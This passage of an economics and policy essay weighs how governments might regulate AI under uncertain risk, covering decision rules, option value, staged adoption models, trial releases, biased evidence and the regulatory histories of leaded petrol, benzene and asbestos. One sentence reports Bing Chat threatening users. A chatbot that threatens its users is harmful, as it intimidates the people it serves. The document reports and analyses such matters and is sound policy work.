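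Suppose that 99 projects in 100 are as Karnofsky describes, and that one in 100 comes from a much wider group with a standard deviation of 1,000. A project with the same estimate of 1,000 and the same error then has about a 0.9% chance of belonging to the wider group, and if it does, its expected value is 500. The best estimate of its value rises from 0.1 to about 4.6. Most past experience would look the same as before, but a small change in beliefs about rare cases has made the estimate 46 times larger.

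Deciding whether advanced AI belongs with ordinary products or with the rare cases raises the same dispute about reference classes. Shrinkage also applies to benefits, so anyone who uses it on the danger has to use it on Bostrom's 1,400 years of life.

### Deciding without a single probability

If no probability is good enough, a government might use a decision rule that requires less information than a probability. Several such rules exist, and they disagree. In the example, the technology causes a loss of $2 trillion if it is dangerous. The government can do nothing, require testing, which costs $10 billion and averts 30% of the loss, or ban the technology, which averts 90% of the loss but gives up benefits worth $900 billion. Figures in the table are in billions of dollars, and the last two columns use the superforecasters' and the AI experts' medians from 2022 only as sample probabilities.

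| Option | Loss if harmless | Loss if dangerous | Greatest regret | Expected loss at 0.38% | Expected loss at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 2,000 | 900 | 7.6 | 60 |
| Testing rule | 10 | 1,410 | 310 | 15.3 | 52 |
| Ban | 900 | 1,100 | 900 | 900.8 | 906 |

Having no rule has the highest expected value if the chance of danger is 0.38%, and the testing rule does if the chance is 3%. The ban would have the highest expected value only if the chance were above about 74%.

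A regulator using maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option, and so would choose the ban, since losing $1,100 billion is better than losing $1,410 billion or $2,000 billion. The regulator would choose the ban even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, giving up $900 billion to avoid a tiny risk. The choice also depends on which outcomes the analyst lists. If the analyst added a scenario in which the ban prevented a cure for a pandemic, and the pandemic cost $3 trillion, the regulator would reject the ban, however unlikely the pandemic was.

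*Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. If the technology proves dangerous, the best choice was the ban, with a loss of 1,100, and the testing rule would lose 310 more. If it proves harmless, the testing rule would have wasted 10. The testing rule's greatest regret is therefore 310, compared with 900 for each of the other options, so it is the minimax regret choice. This method seems sensible, and it needs no probabilities.

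But an irrelevant option can change the result. Suppose someone proposes subsidising the technology, which would gain 1,000 if it is harmless and lose 4,000 if it is dangerous. The subsidy's greatest regret is 2,900, so the government would not choose it. Yet if the technology is harmless, the subsidy is now the best choice in hindsight, so the greatest regret of no rule becomes 1,000 and that of the testing rule becomes 1,010. A proposal the government has rejected therefore leads it to drop the testing rule and do nothing. A lobbyist could use this to defeat a rule by proposing reckless alternatives to it.

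The government could also use a range of probabilities. If it considers anything from 0.38% to 3% plausible, it can rule out the ban, which is far worse than doing nothing throughout the range. It still can't choose between no rule and the testing rule, because each is better in part of the range. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) described a cautious way to choose, which judges each option by the probability in the range that makes it look worst. The expected loss is then 60 with no rule and 52 with the testing rule, so the government requires testing.

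The weakness of this method is that the ends of the range are guesses too. If the top were 1.5% instead of 3%, doing nothing would score 30 and the testing rule 31, so the government would do nothing. If the range ran from 0 to 100%, the method would become maximin and the government would choose the ban. People who disagreed about the probability will disagree about the range, although they may find it easier to agree that 80% is too high than to agree on a single number.

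*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, sets out *robust decision making*, a method that starts from a proposed plan instead of a forecast. Analysts run the plan through many scenarios with different inputs, look for the ones in which it does badly, change the plan and try again. They want a plan that does acceptably well in almost every scenario, even if it is rarely the best.

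Suppose an option in the example is acceptable when its expected loss is at most 10 more than the best option's. Doing nothing is then acceptable only while the chance of danger is below about 3.3%, and the ban only when it is above about 73%. The testing rule is acceptable at every probability up to 75%. Even if testing averted only 3% of the loss, the rule would still be acceptable up to about 52%, because it costs little. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% and someone who thinks it is 20% could therefore both accept the rule without first agreeing on the risk.

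Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that governments choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates, but they add that the policies should be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. The testing rule fails that condition unless it has other benefits, since it wastes $10 billion if the technology is harmless. Home insurance also wastes money if the house never burns down, but it can still be worth buying. Their condition is a good way to find policies that everyone can support, but it is too strict to require of every policy.

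Robust decision making has no agreed definition of "acceptable". If the margin were 5 instead of 10, the testing rule would fail at probabilities below about 0.8%, doing nothing would fail above 2.5%, and no option would pass at every probability. Analysts also have to choose which scenarios to include, and they may leave out the one that matters. Harford recalls strategic planners at a mainframe manufacturer who had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been accurate, but the planners had not thought seriously about whether customers would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

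## When is it better to wait and learn?

The calculations so far assume that a government decides only once whether to regulate. In practice, the government can often wait, learn more and decide later. People who demand strong evidence want the government to wait before it regulates, and people who fear a catastrophe want society to wait before it adopts the technology. Whether waiting is better depends mostly on which mistakes people can undo and on how they would learn.

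### The value of keeping a choice open

The argument for waiting to learn began with decisions about wilderness. A company that dams a canyon can't get the canyon back, but if it waits a year, it can still build the dam. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), showed that waiting has an extra value if people may later learn how much the canyon is worth to them. This is *option value*, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists often call this version "quasi-option value". It doesn't depend on disliking risk, so someone who cares only about average results should count it too. The OECD explains that it arises when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

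Suppose a new technology would bring benefits of 100 in each of two periods if it is safe. If it is dangerous, adopting it in either period brings no benefit and causes an irreversible loss of 1,500. The chance of danger is 10%.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,500 | 30 |
| Wait while studies settle the question | 0.9 × 100 | 90 |
| Wait and learn nothing | never adopt | 0 |

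Under a simple expected-value test, the government would approve the technology because its expected value, 30, is positive. But if studies will settle the question, waiting is worth three times as much, because the government avoids the loss entirely and gives up only one period of benefits.

If only use can reveal the harm, the government learns nothing by waiting. It would face the same 10% risk in the second period, with half of the benefits already gone. Adopting then would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,500 = −60, so a government that waited would never adopt, and adopting now is the better choice.

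The prospect of learning also lowers the action threshold. If the choice were now or never, the government should keep the technology out only if the chance of danger is above 11.8%. If conclusive studies are on the way, it should keep the technology out temporarily if the chance is above 6.25%. A temporary restriction can therefore be justified by weaker evidence than a permanent one, provided the studies take place and are good enough. If a study never gives a false alarm but sometimes misses a real danger, it must detect the danger at least 60% of the time for waiting to be better than adopting now.

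Arrow and Fisher assumed that people would learn more over time whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning". Much of the disagreement among economists about AI is about whether that assumption holds.

### Rules can be irreversible too

Companies also gain by waiting. A firm that isn't sure of demand may put off building a factory because it can't get its money back if nobody buys the product. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made this argument well known in a 1994 book on investment, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how it relates to the argument about wilderness. Pindyck then applied the investment argument to regulation in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000). The costs a rule imposes can be as irreversible as the damage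 it prevents, which is a reason to wait before regulating.

Suppose a factory's fumes have a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case they will do $300 million of harm a year for two years. A filter would prevent all the harm, at an unrecoverable cost of $100 million. Requiring the filter now is worth 0.2 × 600 − 100, or $20 million. Waiting a year for a conclusive study is worth 0.2 × (300 − 100), or $40 million. The government should therefore wait, even though requiring the filter now has a positive expected value.

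Now suppose that one year of harmful fumes would permanently ruin a nearby lake, causing the whole $600 million of harm. A filter installed next year would be useless, so waiting has no value and the government should require the filter now.

The advice to wait until we know more doesn't favour either regulating or holding off until someone has compared the permanent effects of getting each one wrong. A legislature that requires developers to file reports can drop the requirement next year with little harm done. But a moratorium of several years denies some people benefits they can never recover, and publishing a model that anyone can copy can't be undone either.

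### When learning is a reason for less caution

The prospect of learning can justify taking more risk today, even when the worry is about lasting harm. *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), by Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich, shows this with a model in which people consume something that adds to a stock of pollution and later learn more about how toxic it is. Better knowledge will let them use whatever they have left more wisely, which is a reason to pollute less now and leave more for later. But because that knowledge will also make them better off later, they have a reason to sacrifice less now.

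Which effect is stronger depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Let γ be the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. In the standard family of cases, the prospect of learning calls for more caution if γ is below 1 and less caution if it is above 1. At exactly 1, every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, and the two effects cancel. Charles Jones's answer about how much extinction risk to accept also depended on γ. Economists often use values above 1, which would make the prospect of learning a reason for less caution.

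That result assumes people can clean up the pollution if the news is bad. If they can't, they have another reason to be careful now, which may or may not outweigh the other effect. The two-period example above avoids this complication because it counts every unit of benefit equally (γ = 0), so it makes the case for waiting look somewhat more general than it is.

### Why faster progress might call for slower adoption

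*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), is the best-known application of these ideas to AI. It describes an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that can't stop using chatbots even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

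Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at random, with the same chance each year, so every quiet year makes it less likely that there will be one at all. A sector should adopt the new technology when

gain this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

The left side grows as the new technology improves relative to the old one, and the chance of disaster falls as years pass without one. Sectors where the damage would be small should therefore adopt first, and more dangerous ones later. Adopting everywhere at once would expose every sector before anyone had learned how likely a disaster is.

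To illustrate, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to cover lesser harms. If it is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and future output is discounted at 4% a year. Their formula then gives these shares of the economy that should be using the new technology:

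| Years from the start | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years for the slower technology and almost 60 for the faster one. Adoption of the faster technology is slightly ahead at first, because it becomes useful sooner, but then falls far behind.

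Faster growth in a technology strengthens the case for waiting, partly because the damage grows with the technology. A sector that can't stop using it would face fast-growing damage. Delay also sacrifices relatively little when growth is high, because most of the technology's value lies in the distant future, and society can still have nearly all of it after waiting a few years.

Private firms would adopt the technology faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. In another illustration, firms in a sector where the damage is four times output act as if it were only twice output. With the slower technology, about 92% of the economy would then have adopted it after 30 years, instead of 29%. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this outcome by keeping the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. The government would need to know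 roughly which sectors those are, but not the exact damage in each.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The paradox that faster growth calls for slower adoption depends on damage rising with capability. In their online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman rerun the model with damage fixed at its starting level. Faster growth then calls for faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker at both growth rates than in the original model. They argue that damage from AI probably does rise with capability, since a system that writes better also writes better disinformation. That is plausible for misuse, but it isn't true of every harm. For example, a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice does less damage as it improves.

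The damage must also be larger than everything the sector produces with the new technology. In sectors where the damage is smaller, faster growth is again a reason to adopt the technology faster, though still gradually.

The result also depends heavily on the distant future. Suppose a sector with damage three times its output is stuck from the first day. In the model, it loses the equivalent of about 190 years of today's output if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, but 1,050 years if it improves by 3.8%. The second figure is so large because 3.8% growth almost cancels the 4% discount rate, so damage centuries from now counts nearly as much as damage today. At 4% growth the loss would be infinite, so Acemoglu and Lensman have to rule that case out. Weitzman's dismal theorem has a similar problem, since its answer depends on where the calculation is cut off. If people could repair or replace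 the harmful systems within 30 years, the two losses would be much closer.

The model also assumes that a year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safer in general, even though it will be far more capable later. In the illustration, twenty such years would lower the chance of disaster from 20% to about 8%. With AI, safe years with weak systems may reveal little about strong ones. If so, society learns more slowly than the model implies. This weakens the case for delay because waiting teaches less, but also strengthens it because the danger remains.

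The other assumption is Arrow and Fisher's independent learning, which means that society finds out about the disaster at the same speed whether every hospital uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification and say that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, and they advise caution about their conclusions. Their calibration shows that an uneven rollout, with the most dangerous uses last, can make sense even for a government that doesn't mind risk, but it shouldn't be read as a recommended 40-year timetable.

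### What if people learn only by using it?

The economist Joshua Gans reversed the learning assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, people can discover a harm only by using the technology, and the more widely they use it, the more likely they are to discover the harm.

Suppose the harm stops when people stop using the technology. Using it brings a benefit of 100 per period, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous and also does 1,500 of damage per period. Adopting it everywhere therefore loses 50 on average in the first period (100 − 0.1 × 1,500). First-period use also reveals whether the technology is safe, so the government can stop if it is dangerous and continue if it is safe. The 90% chance of gaining another 100 is worth 90 on average in the second period. If both periods count equally, the expected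 total is 90 − 50 = 40, so adoption is worthwhile. With these payoffs, the government should adopt if the chance of danger is below 12.5%, compared with 6.7% if it could not learn from the first period.

Gans finds that a partial rollout can be best if adoption is irreversible. With the same figures and a 7.5% chance of danger, adopting everywhere loses 25 on average, never adopting is worth 0, and adopting in 44% of the economy is worth about 8 by his equations. The partial rollout gives a reasonable chance of spotting the danger while more than half of the economy can still stay out.

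Gans compares these cases with learning that needs no adoption, which he calls lab learning. In the table, an optimist is a planner who would adopt on present evidence, and a pessimist is one who would not. Each entry gives the effect on early adoption compared with a world where learning is impossible.

| How people learn | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist unless the risk is too high |
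| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman more about where the evidence comes from than about how dangerous AI is. Gans thinks lab studies work best for products that behave the same way in the lab as in the world, as many drugs and building materials do, and less well when the effect depends on how people respond. A lab study might show that a chatbot makes homework easier to fake, but not how schools and students will adapt over ten years.

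That seems right for the harms Gans mainly has in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which he considers similar to harms that computers and the internet brought. It is a poor guide to catastrophes. In his model, the planner learns that the technology is harmful when the damage occurs, then stops using it and carries on, but a society can't do that after a disaster it doesn't survive. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen doesn't require releasing the model to the public, so learning about that danger in the lab is possible and far less harmful.

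### Trying it on a few people first

A trial release is an obvious compromise. In the two-period example, suppose that only use can reveal the danger, that releasing the technology to 5% of users is enough to reveal it, and that the loss is proportional to the number of users. A trial followed by full release if it reveals no danger is worth 0.9 × (5 + 100) − 0.1 × 75 = 87. That is almost as good as the 90 from conclusive studies, and much better than the 30 from adopting everywhere at once.

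If a single user can trigger the whole loss of 1,500, the same trial is worth 0.9 × 105 − 0.1 × 1,500 = −55.5. It would be worse than either never adopting the technology or adopting it everywhere, because it carries the full risk for a fraction of the first period's benefit. Trials suit harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad advice or addictive design, but not a system that might be dangerous in the hands of one terrorist.

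Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) work out in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* how a government should run such trials when it disagrees with the developer about the risk. If the expected harm is small enough, the government allows full release at once. Otherwise, it limits the release to a set number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the product for everyone or order its withdrawal. In their model, the first few users provide the most information, so some testing is always worthwhile when the outcome could change the decision. An unregulated developer would test on too many people because it doesn't bear most of the harm.

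Economists usually prefer to tax a harm and let companies decide how to respond. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that this fails when developers are more optimistic than everyone else. A tax on harm doesn't deter a developer that is sure its product is harmless, because the developer never expects to pay. The government could charge in advance and adjust the tax for the developer's optimism, but it can't observe what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be worried to pay less. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes, and even when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. However, Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), which uses a separate model of competing research directions, finds that liability, which makes companies pay after the harm, does better than advance restrictions in many scenarios.

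The United Kingdom's financial regulator introduced limited trials for new products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since done something similar. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about its risks before a wider release. They write that when they first presented their theory, people often found it implausible that a company would do this. One voluntary case doesn't show that companies will restrict access when a competitor is about to release a similar product.

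Their argument depends on two assumptions that a sceptic of regulation could fairly reject: that success should be measured by society's beliefs about the risk, and that developers are never more worried than society. If it is the government that misjudges the risk, the same powers would let it hold back good products after a disappointing trial. They also assume that a release can be reversed. If it can't be, a trial has no value in their model, and the best policy is the plain expected-value rule, which allows whatever has expected benefits above its expected costs and forbids the rest. Applying that rule still requires guessing the probabilities, which is difficult.

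### Does waiting produce evidence?

All of these models assume that evidence arrives through time, use or trials, and that it is unbiased. But Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence about AI is biased in ways that make some harms look smaller than they are.

Companies choose what to disclose. Casper and colleagues write that before 2020, developers of most leading AI systems made their code, models and methods widely available. Developers have since become more selective. Microsoft, for example, was selective in what it disclosed about Bing Chat's threats to users.

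Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult an ethnic group, and testers can easily check whether it does. But such models still associate different groups with different words and ideas, which is much harder to detect and correct. Standard tests may not help, since a study cited by Casper and colleagues found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly measured a model's general capability. Waiting doesn't solve this problem unless someone invents better measurements.

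Regulators who wait for observed harm before acting on an unprecedented risk will see a reassuring record until the disaster happens, just as the space shuttle's record looked good before the loss of *Challenger*.

Finally, Casper and colleagues worry about who does the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues also cite research which found that a large majority of the academic computer scientists it examined had worked for big technology companies or received money from them. A review of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found that they emphasised performance far more than users' rights or ethics. These facts show that the industry could influence the results, but they don't show that it has. The review also covers only papers published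 before most current systems existed. The worry is still reasonable, because other industries have paid to create doubt about their products' dangers.

Bias can also make AI look more dangerous than it is, so none of this shows that AI is more dangerous than published research suggests. A researcher who finds alarming behaviour gets more attention than one who finds nothing, and a company may exaggerate its product's dangers to make it sound powerful or to invite rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Some companies have published results that were bad for them, including tests that could not rule out that their systems would help with biological weapons. And if people may dismiss every reassuring study because the field is biased, no evidence could change their minds.

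This reply is right that bias doesn't show what the truth is, but that doesn't justify treating a developer's silence as reassurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a real danger, and the developer's tests would catch it 80% of the time. If the developer always publishes its results, hearing no bad news lowers the chance of danger to about 2%. If it publishes bad results only half the time, hearing no bad news lowers the chance to about 6%.

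In the two-period example, selective publication would make waiting for the developer's results worth nothing, compared with 90 if the studies were conclusive and honest. The government would learn of a real danger only 40% of the time, short of the 60% needed to make waiting worthwhile. Casper and colleagues' argument therefore undermines the case for delaying adoption as well as regulation. It mainly supports changing who produces the evidence, and they draw the same conclusion when they call for rules meant to generate evidence.

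More evidence might not settle the argument either. The follow-up to the 2022 forecasting tournament suggested that worried experts and sceptics would still disagree in 2030, so a government that waits for them to agree may wait indefinitely.

### Control gets harder as knowledge improves

Waiting to regulate has another drawback, known as the *Collingridge dilemma* after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a society can change it easily but doesn't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the most serious problem with the motor car was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Few people then could have foreseen suburbs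 where nobody can buy food without driving, and a government that dislikes those suburbs now can't simply take away the cars because residents depend on them.

The dilemma is a problem for Gans's most optimistic case, in which society adopts a technology everywhere, discovers the harm and then stops, because the wide adoption that reveals the harm also makes stopping difficult. Reversibility usually declines gradually as people come to depend on a technology, whereas in these models it is fixed.

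Collingridge thought governments should favour decisions that are easy to correct, rather than try harder to predict a technology's effects. He also thought they should avoid depending on any technology so heavily that they can't change course. A hospital can follow this advice by keeping enough trained staff to work without its AI system for a week. It loses some of the savings but can still switch the system off.

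The advice also applies to rules, and it doesn't always favour acting early. An early ban can be as hard to correct as a late one if researchers leave and companies never form.

Trial releases are meant to help regulators learn about a technology while it is still easy to control, but they can't reveal effects that appear only at scale. A chatbot that does a junior lawyer's work may help the first thousand firms that try it. But regulators will find out whether anyone still trains junior lawyers only when nearly every firm uses such a chatbot.

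## What happened when regulators had to prove harm first?

American drivers burned leaded petrol for fifty years before the federal government limited its lead content to protect public health. For most of that time, anyone who wanted a limit had to show that lead from cars was harming the public. Regulators later faced similar demands over benzene and asbestos, but the courts required different proof in each case.

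### Leaded petrol

General Motors engineers discovered in 1921 that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924, five men died and dozens fell ill after making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and the additive's makers suspended sales while a committee of experts investigated for the US Surgeon General.

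The committee examined about 250 drivers and garage workers in Ohio. It found no lead poisoning that it could blame on the petrol, and reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that wider and longer use might cause harm that a study of a few months could not detect, and it wanted public money for further research. The government left most of that research to the industry.

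For the next forty years, the leading American authority on the subject was Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. Kehoe had promised in 1925 that the industry would stop selling it if anyone could show an actual danger to the public, but the industry paid for his laboratory, which produced much of the evidence. He argued that lead was natural in the human body and harmless below the level that caused obvious symptoms, partly because people who lived far from traffic also had lead in their blood. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson replied that their lead came from pollution too, and that Americans carried about a hundred times as much as they naturally would. If Patterson was right, testing people who lived far from traffic could not show how much lead was natural.

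In 1970, Congress let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Three years later, the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. The industry sued, and a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit set the rule aside. The full court then upheld it by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

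The Ethyl Corporation and its allies wanted proof of actual harm, and the judges explained why nobody could supply it. Cars had emitted lead at the levels of the time for only 15 to 20 years, so nobody had been exposed to those levels for a lifetime. Everybody breathed some of the lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. People also took in lead from food and old paint, which made the effect of leaded petrol hard to isolate. And researchers could not ethically give people harmful doses of lead to get results sooner.

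Ethyl also argued that the harm should at least be probable. Judge J. Skelly Wright answered that danger depends on both probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can justify a rule, and so can a greater risk of a lesser harm. This is close to the expected-value approach, though the D.C. Circuit didn't ask the EPA to calculate anything. The EPA could not act on "hunches or wild guesses", but the court accepted "the inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies" without requiring one decisive study.

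Ethyl also argued that the government could regulate lead from petrol only if that lead was dangerous "in and of itself". The court imagined a person whose blood contained 60 micrograms of lead per 100 grams, half from the air and half from food. Neither half would be dangerous alone, but the total would be. On Ethyl's reasoning, the government could never regulate either source. Wright compared this to asking what the fifteenth sleeping pill does to someone who has already swallowed fourteen. Regulators could make the same mistake with marginal risk if they don't add it to the risks people already face before deciding whether it matters.

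Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that Americans' average blood lead fell 37% between 1976 and 1980, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, while refiners cut their use of lead by roughly half. Pirkle and colleagues reported in 1994 that the average had dropped to 2.8 by 1988–1991.

The health rule was only partly responsible. The EPA had separately required petrol stations to stock unleaded fuel, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean a car's exhaust. The D.C. Circuit noted that facts can settle whether a device is damaged, and the EPA could prove harm to converters much more easily than harm to children.

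Refiners replaced much of the lead with a chemical called MTBE, which by the end of the 1990s had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater, as McGarity recounts in *MTBE*. Before the EPA could prohibit an additive, Congress required it to find that the likely replacement would not produce equally dangerous emissions. But the EPA was reducing lead rather than prohibiting it, so the court thought the requirement did not apply on its face. Even if it had applied, a check on emissions might well have missed leaking tanks.

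### Benzene

Benzene is a liquid that companies use to make solvents, detergents and pesticides. Doctors have known since 1897 that its vapour can destroy bone marrow, according to Infante's *Benzene*. Benzene's link to leukaemia was harder to establish because, as *Leukemia and Benzene* explains, a worker's blood count can fall within months, while leukaemia may take years to appear. Even so, Italian researchers had found ten cases of leukaemia among benzene workers by 1938.

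In 1971, the US Department of Labor made an existing voluntary standard of 10 parts of benzene per million parts of air (ppm) the legal limit for workplaces. The research institute that advised the department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) called a link between benzene and leukaemia a "distinct possibility" in 1974, and by 1976 considered the proof "conclusive". A study of two Ohio factories then found at least five times as much leukaemia as expected. In 1978, OSHA lowered the limit to 1 ppm.

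Almost all of this evidence came from workers who had breathed far more than 10 ppm. The only study to suggest a risk below that level found three leukaemia deaths among 594 Dow Chemical workers, when 0.2 would have been normal, and the researchers doubted that benzene was the cause. OSHA relied instead on its general policy for anything that causes cancer, which was to assume that no amount was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could afford. This was a strong form of the precautionary principle.

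The Supreme Court rejected the new limit in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm of benzene presented a significant risk. He said OSHA didn't need certainty or have to wait for deaths, and could use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, he wrote, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour.

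In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, only three of the nine justices signed the passage about the burden of proof in Stevens's opinion. Marshall wrote for the four dissenters that Stevens had ignored the plain meaning of the law. The government has nevertheless treated the significant-risk test as binding ever since.

Under the more-likely-than-not test, a chemical can count as a significant risk while one that is deadlier on average does not. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a chemical kills one worker in 100 over a career, and a 60% chance that it is harmless. On average it kills 4 workers in 1,000. A second chemical has a 60% chance of killing one worker in 1,000 and is otherwise harmless, so it kills 0.6 in 1,000 on average. If "significant" means one in 1,000, only the second chemical meets the test, although the first is almost seven times as deadly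 on average. Under Wright's approach in the petrol case, the first would have been the greater danger. OSHA could avoid the problem by averaging first and calling the resulting 4 in 1,000 the risk, but Stevens did not say whether it may.

A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided that OSHA need not weigh costs against benefits once it has found a significant risk (*Court upholds OSHA cotton dust exposure standards*). Under American workplace law, a rule therefore needs good evidence of danger but doesn't have to pass an expected-value test showing that its benefits exceed its costs.

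### How many people died because of the delay?

OSHA reissued the 1 ppm limit in *Benzene* (1987), effective that December. By then it had better evidence. *Benzene and leukemia. An epidemiologic risk assessment* (1987), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, had estimated each worker's past exposure and found 3.4 times the expected number of leukaemia deaths (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.4).

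William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated the deaths caused by the delay in lowering the benzene limit in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* (1989). They combined estimates of how many people worked with benzene, and at what levels, with leukaemia rates from three earlier studies. They concluded that exposure above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths. An industry witness had told OSHA that the lower limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years, which would be at most three between 1978 and 1987.

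The highest estimate is 16 times the lowest, and the range depends on a contested assumption. Nicholson and Landrigan assumed that halving the exposure halves the deaths, however low the exposure. OSHA had made much the same assumption in 1978, and the Supreme Court had refused to accept it as a substitute for evidence. *Leukemia after exposure to benzene*, a later study of the same group of workers, found that the risk also changes with time after exposure, which earlier risk assessments had ignored. The evidence available around 1980 was mixed too. Rushton and Alderson (1981) studied workers at eight British oil refineries and found no overall excess of leukaemia deaths, although men with medium or high exposure seemed to be at greater risk than the rest.

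Most of the delay came after the Supreme Court ruled in July 1980, when OSHA was free to make the finding that Stevens wanted. Public Health Watch's *The science on benzene keeps getting scarier. Industry remains in denial* (2023) overstates the courts' role when it says the American Petroleum Institute "bottled up the rule in court for nearly a decade".

The original rule might not have passed an expected-value test. OSHA expected it to cost $266 million for equipment, about $200 million to operate in the first year, and $34 million a year after that. That comes to about $740 million over nine years, or between $1.5 million and $25 million for each leukaemia death prevented. Prices have since risen about fivefold, so the range is roughly $7.5 million to $120 million in today's money. US agencies now consider it worth spending about $10 million to prevent a death. The cost per death prevented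 would be lower than these figures, since the equipment would have lasted longer than nine years and benzene also causes other fatal diseases. Even so, whether the delay was a disaster or a defensible decision depends on the death toll, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

OSHA did not attempt this comparison in 1978. Under its policy, it would have set the same limit whether the rule saved three lives or three hundred, and Stevens was right to object.

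### Asbestos

Everyone in the asbestos case accepted that the material was deadly. When Congress wrote the workplace safety law in 1970, a Senate committee noted that 20,000 of 50,000 people who had worked with insulation were likely to die of asbestosis, lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Stevens cited those figures in the benzene opinion. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA ordered companies to phase out almost every product that contained asbestos.

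The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA act against an "unreasonable risk" but told it to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban, which had been issued under that law. The judges accepted that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure, but objected that the EPA had compared a ban only with doing nothing and had not worked out whether a milder measure, such as warning labels, would be enough. They also thought it had paid too little attention to the dangers of substitutes, including the possibility that cars with asbestos-free brakes would crash more often.

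The EPA expected the ban to save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 if it discounted future lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. For some products, the cost per life saved was far above the average, and for asbestos pipe it was at least $43 million. The judges remarked that over the same period, swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many Americans as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

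The court was demanding evidence about the remedy, as Newsom did in the debate over SB 1047. The demand was partly reasonable, because the government could save more than one life by spending $43 million on something else. But the court required the EPA to show, for every product, that each milder measure on a list was inadequate. A regulator without the resources to show this couldn't ban a substance even with proof that it kills people. After losing the case, the EPA banned no other existing chemical under that part of the law for more than 25 years.

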